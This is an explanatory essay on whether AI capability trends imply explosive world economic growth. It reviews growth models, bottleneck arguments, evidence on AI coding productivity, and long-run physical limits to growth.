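The exponential compares well with other rising curves for about two years, although Moss's comparison could not rule out an S-curve. Over longer periods, even the rising curves give different forecasts. Kwa notes that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls how much harder or easier each further doubling becomes, can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Existing data barely constrain this setting.

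The drivers of AI progress can probably keep growing until the end of 2027. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR also said it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times. After 2027, spending is the clearest constraint, because the largest companies already invest nearly all the cash their operations bring in.

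| Test | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable measure | Passes up to about 16 hours, fails above that | Many tasks of several days or weeks, timed on people |
| Long enough record | Passes for the trend since 2019, fails for the trend since 2024 | Two more years at the recent pace |
| Agreement with other curves | Passes among rising curves to about 2028, though an S-curve remains possible | Reliable horizons of a month or more, or several new models with no gain |
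| Success on unseen data | Passes for about one year ahead, with errors of up to a factor of four | Results for forecasts that fall due in 2027 and 2028 |
| Drivers with room left | Probably passes to the end of 2027, doubtful afterwards | Investment plans for 2028, and unredacted evidence of how much AI speeds up research |
| Forecast shorter than the record | Passes for 2027 with seven years of data, borderline with two, fails for the 2030s on the recent trend | A longer record at the recent pace |

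## Whether a steep AI trend implies faster growth of the world economy

AI could keep improving at its recent pace without having much effect on the world economy. Some forecasters instead expect world output to grow by 30 percent a year or more. At 30 percent, output would double every 2.6 years, compared with every 21 years at the growth rate since 2000. They often defend this forecast by pointing out that growth has sped up before.

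Tom Davidson set out this argument at length in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He called growth above 30 percent a year "explosive" and asked whether it could happen by 2100. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same threshold but counts only output above its previous peak, which excludes recoveries from disasters.

### The feedback loop that broke around 1880

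Davidson starts from Kremer's feedback loop, in which more output led to more people and so to more ideas. Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Until about 1880, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable. Birth rates in the richer countries then fell even though incomes were rising, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output still made people richer and better educated, but it no longer increased the population, and growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at about 2 percent a year.

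AI that could do any job would make labour accumulable again, because a growing economy could simply buy more of it. Erdil and Besiroglu express the mechanism as

output = A × K^β

where A is the level of technology, K is everything that investment can increase, and β sets how strongly output responds to K. Ideas get harder to find, so they estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises A by a factor of only 2^0.32, or 25 percent. Suppose that output doubles and the economy spends the extra on both K and research. The amount it can produce is then multiplied by

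2^(β + 0.32)

At present K covers machines and buildings but not workers, and β is about 0.3. A doubling then funds only a 1.5-fold increase in the next round, so the loop fades. If K also included AI workers, β would be about 1 and a doubling would fund a 2.5-fold increase, so each round of growth would be larger than the last. The loop sustains itself when β is above 0.68.

Growth could even reach 30 percent without any new ideas, provided that AI workers were cheap. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model this requires

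cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. From chip prices and an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, they put the cost at $15,000, which makes an investment share of 20 percent sufficient. Western countries have often invested that much. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, however, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Chip prices were halving about every 2.5 years, so they would make up that difference in about eight years. The estimate leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical work.

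### A growth rate far outside the record

One objection is that no large economy has grown at close to 30 percent a year. China's growth averaged 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, when it was adopting technology that other countries had already developed.

Davidson answers that the same reasoning would have failed in the past. In Roodman's data, world growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, and each rate was far above any before it. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the highest past rate as a ceiling, but a weaker one to someone who merely doubts that growth will rise tenfold by 2100, since Davidson accepts that no comparable rise has happened so quickly. He argues that the intervals between such rises have been shrinking, but there are only two such intervals, and growth has slowed since the 1960s.

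Roodman's model gives 2043 as the median for the first year of explosive growth, but when Davidson accounted for the slowdown by starting from the actual growth rate, the date was about 40 years later.

Critics prefer the shorter and better-measured record of the richest countries. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, by Ramani and Wang, points out that trend growth in output per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year. Electricity, computers and the internet did not change that, so the essay argues that expecting AI to be different requires strong evidence. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, which is sympathetic to forecasts of faster growth, calls the demand for very good arguments a reasonable first reaction.

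Most economists seem to share the doubt. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average to 2100, and the mean forecast was 2.1 percent. But they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10, and the survey did not mention AI or the long acceleration before 1900. Their answers are therefore better evidence about growth without AI that can replace workers than about growth with it.

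Erdil and Besiroglu reply that earlier inventions left labour as the one major input that investment could not increase. Computers, for example, made office workers more productive, but investment could not produce more office workers. This reply applies only to AI that can replace people in nearly all jobs, so an important question is what would happen if AI could replace them in most jobs but not nearly all.

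### Tasks that hold back the rest

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that the sectors that improve least can hold back a whole economy. Ramani and Wang illustrate this with an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy might only double, because essays can't substitute for buildings. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) makes the same point with chips. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, since somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

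How strong this effect is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, consider an extreme case in which AI does some tasks in unlimited amounts and the rest do not change. Output is then multiplied by

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

where f is the share of costs that goes to the tasks AI can't do. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so with σ = 0.5 unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. Cognitive work accounts for perhaps a third. Automating all of it would raise output by less than a fifth with σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and by half with σ = 0.5.

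This formula assumes that the displaced workers and machines stay idle. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that they move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the gain by a further 1/f. The table applies both versions to an economy in which AI can do all but 10 percent of the work.

| Elasticity σ | Output if displaced resources stay idle | Output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
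| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 215 times | 2,150 times |

For growth to average more than 30 percent a year, a 100-fold rise would have to take less than about 18 years, and a 2.7-fold rise less than about four. The second column is probably more accurate over a year or two, and the third over a few decades, because programmers can retrain as electricians but not quickly. Both columns overstate the near-term effect because they assume an unlimited supply of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

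The remaining 10 percent might include physical work, work that depends on experience nobody has written down, and work that the law or the public reserves for people. Ramani and Wang note that London Underground drivers earn almost twice the national median, even though the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades. They add that housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which are all heavily regulated and partly physical, make up more than a third of the US economy.

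Davidson accepts that one essential task could eventually hold growth down, but he argues that growth could be explosive for years before that task took up most of people's spending, and that firms might reorganise their work to do without it. He also thinks that one country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough for explosive growth. This is plausible if the obstacle is a rule about who may drive a train, but less so if it is a physical skill that no robot has.

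### What the models predict

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth. They judged regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, unreliable AI and faulty statistics each "unlikely" to prevent it. They thought it "very unlikely" that the increasing difficulty of research, a preference for human workers, the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth, or physical limits would prevent it. Yet they concluded that explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not, even if AI can do nearly all work.

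Several weak objections can add up to a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 10 percent, "very unlikely" means 3 percent, and the objections are independent. The chance that at least one of them prevents explosive growth is then 48 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections are probably positively correlated, which would lower this figure.

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three if AI could replace workers, and the chance of such AI arriving in time at more than 30 percent. Multiplying these lower limits gives at least 10 percent, and his overall estimate was about 30 percent. He also considered a model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which growth stays steady because new firms keep entering and spread research more thinly. Davidson doubted this model because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the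 population, whereas many markets have become more concentrated.

Jones and Tonetti simulated the future with a model fitted to past automation. They estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the growth in productivity since then would not have happened. Their model includes the feedback from automation to research and back, but its results depend on how fast machines improve:

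| Assumption | Growth by 2040 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve as in US private business since 1950 | Little above 2 percent | 2.5 percent in 2075 |
| Machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry | 9.6 percent | Infinite output around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the first case, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The second case starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice what the United States has achieved, which is a reason to doubt its dates. Both cases depend on estimates of which tasks firms had automated in each year. Jones and Tonetti got these estimates by asking ChatGPT, and they call them a "heroic measurement".

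The figures are also still changing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply from July, gives the fastest scenario as 13 percent growth by 2040, up from 9.6 in the March version. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of this disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. A steeper capability chart cannot settle the disagreement because it doesn't cover the tasks AI doesn't do.

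### From more code to more software

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks, since AI is better at coding than at most other work and researchers can count what developers produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a May 2026 working paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, combines the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of their AI use. It matches developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers and compares what happened afterwards.

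Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured by how often developers saved changes to a project, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a line of code. The cumulative gain was 140 percent once developers also had agents that work with them interactively, and 180 percent once they also had agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases, the versions made available to users, rose by only 30 percent. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

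The gap is even wider if one counts lines of code. Quartz (2026) reports that the newest tools produced 741 percent more lines but only 20 percent more releases. Earlier tools had much smaller effects. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that they had raised programmers' productivity 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, with the entire gain among experienced programmers.

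Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, even lower than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. With that elasticity, if coding were half the cost of a release and became free and unlimited, the formula above would give only 26 percent more releases. If developers also moved all the time they saved into reviewing and testing, there would be 2.5 times as many releases as before. The actual increase of 30 percent is close to the 26 percent predicted without that shift, which suggests that teams have not yet reorganised much, although coding's true share of the cost may not be half.

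These results are good evidence that a large gain in capability can produce a small gain in output within the first few years. They are weaker evidence about the long run, because AI may take over reviewing and testing too, and teams may change how they work. A count of releases also doesn't measure improvements in quality. These caveats are less able to explain the flat use of apps. People have limited hours to spend on software, so demand can hold back output even after the bottlenecks in production are gone.

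### How long today's growth can last

People who call 30 percent growth absurd usually treat growth of about 3 percent as normal. On a long enough view, that is also impossible to sustain. The time that output takes to grow by a given factor is

years = ln(factor) / ln(1 + growth rate)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries at least 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and that built-up areas cover 1.5 percent of habitable land. The table shows how soon an economy would reach these limits if it needed energy and land in proportion to its output. The last row uses a rough upper limit of 10⁷⁰ for the number of atoms in our galaxy.

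| Limit | Growth factor | At 2 percent | At 3.4 percent | At 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All habitable land built up | 67 | 210 years | 130 years | 16 years |
| All sunlight in use | 1,000 | 350 years | 210 years | 26 years |
| One present-day world economy per atom in the galaxy | 10⁷⁰ | 8,100 years | 4,800 years | 610 years |

Better technology would postpone the first two limits, but not for long. If each unit of output needed a thousandth of the energy it does now, growth at 3.4 percent would use up the saving in another 210 years. The last row already allows for almost any improvement, since each atom would have to support as much output as the whole world produces now. It also overstates the space available, since even at the speed of light people could reach only a small part of the galaxy in 4,800 years.

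Farming has existed for about twice that long, so the present growth rate can only last for a fairly short part of human history. That removes one reason for treating it as the natural state of the economy. But it doesn't make an acceleration any more likely, because growth could just as well slow down. A limit thousands of years away is also almost no help in forecasting growth this century.

### What the historical argument can establish

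Past accelerations show that a much faster growth rate is possible, so explosive growth can't be ruled out just because it seems strange. We can't tell from them when another acceleration would happen, as the 40-year shift in Davidson's forecast shows, or whether AI would cause it. Whether AI could have a similar effect depends on how much human work it can replace.

An acceleration in growth should show up in part of the economy first. Davidson notes that manufacturing was growing much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution visibly affected total output. He cites seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus ran on US data up to 2014. Five showed no approach to explosive growth, and the other two showed an approach so slow that explosive growth would not arrive until around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040 but not against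 it later in the century.

Since then, investment by the largest technology companies, much of it for AI, has become a candidate. It is growing by roughly 80 percent a year, but it is only about 0.6 percent of world output, so it adds at most half a percentage point to world growth, and less if some of the money would otherwise have gone to something else. Explosive growth would also require a comparable rise in what AI produces, not just in spending on it.
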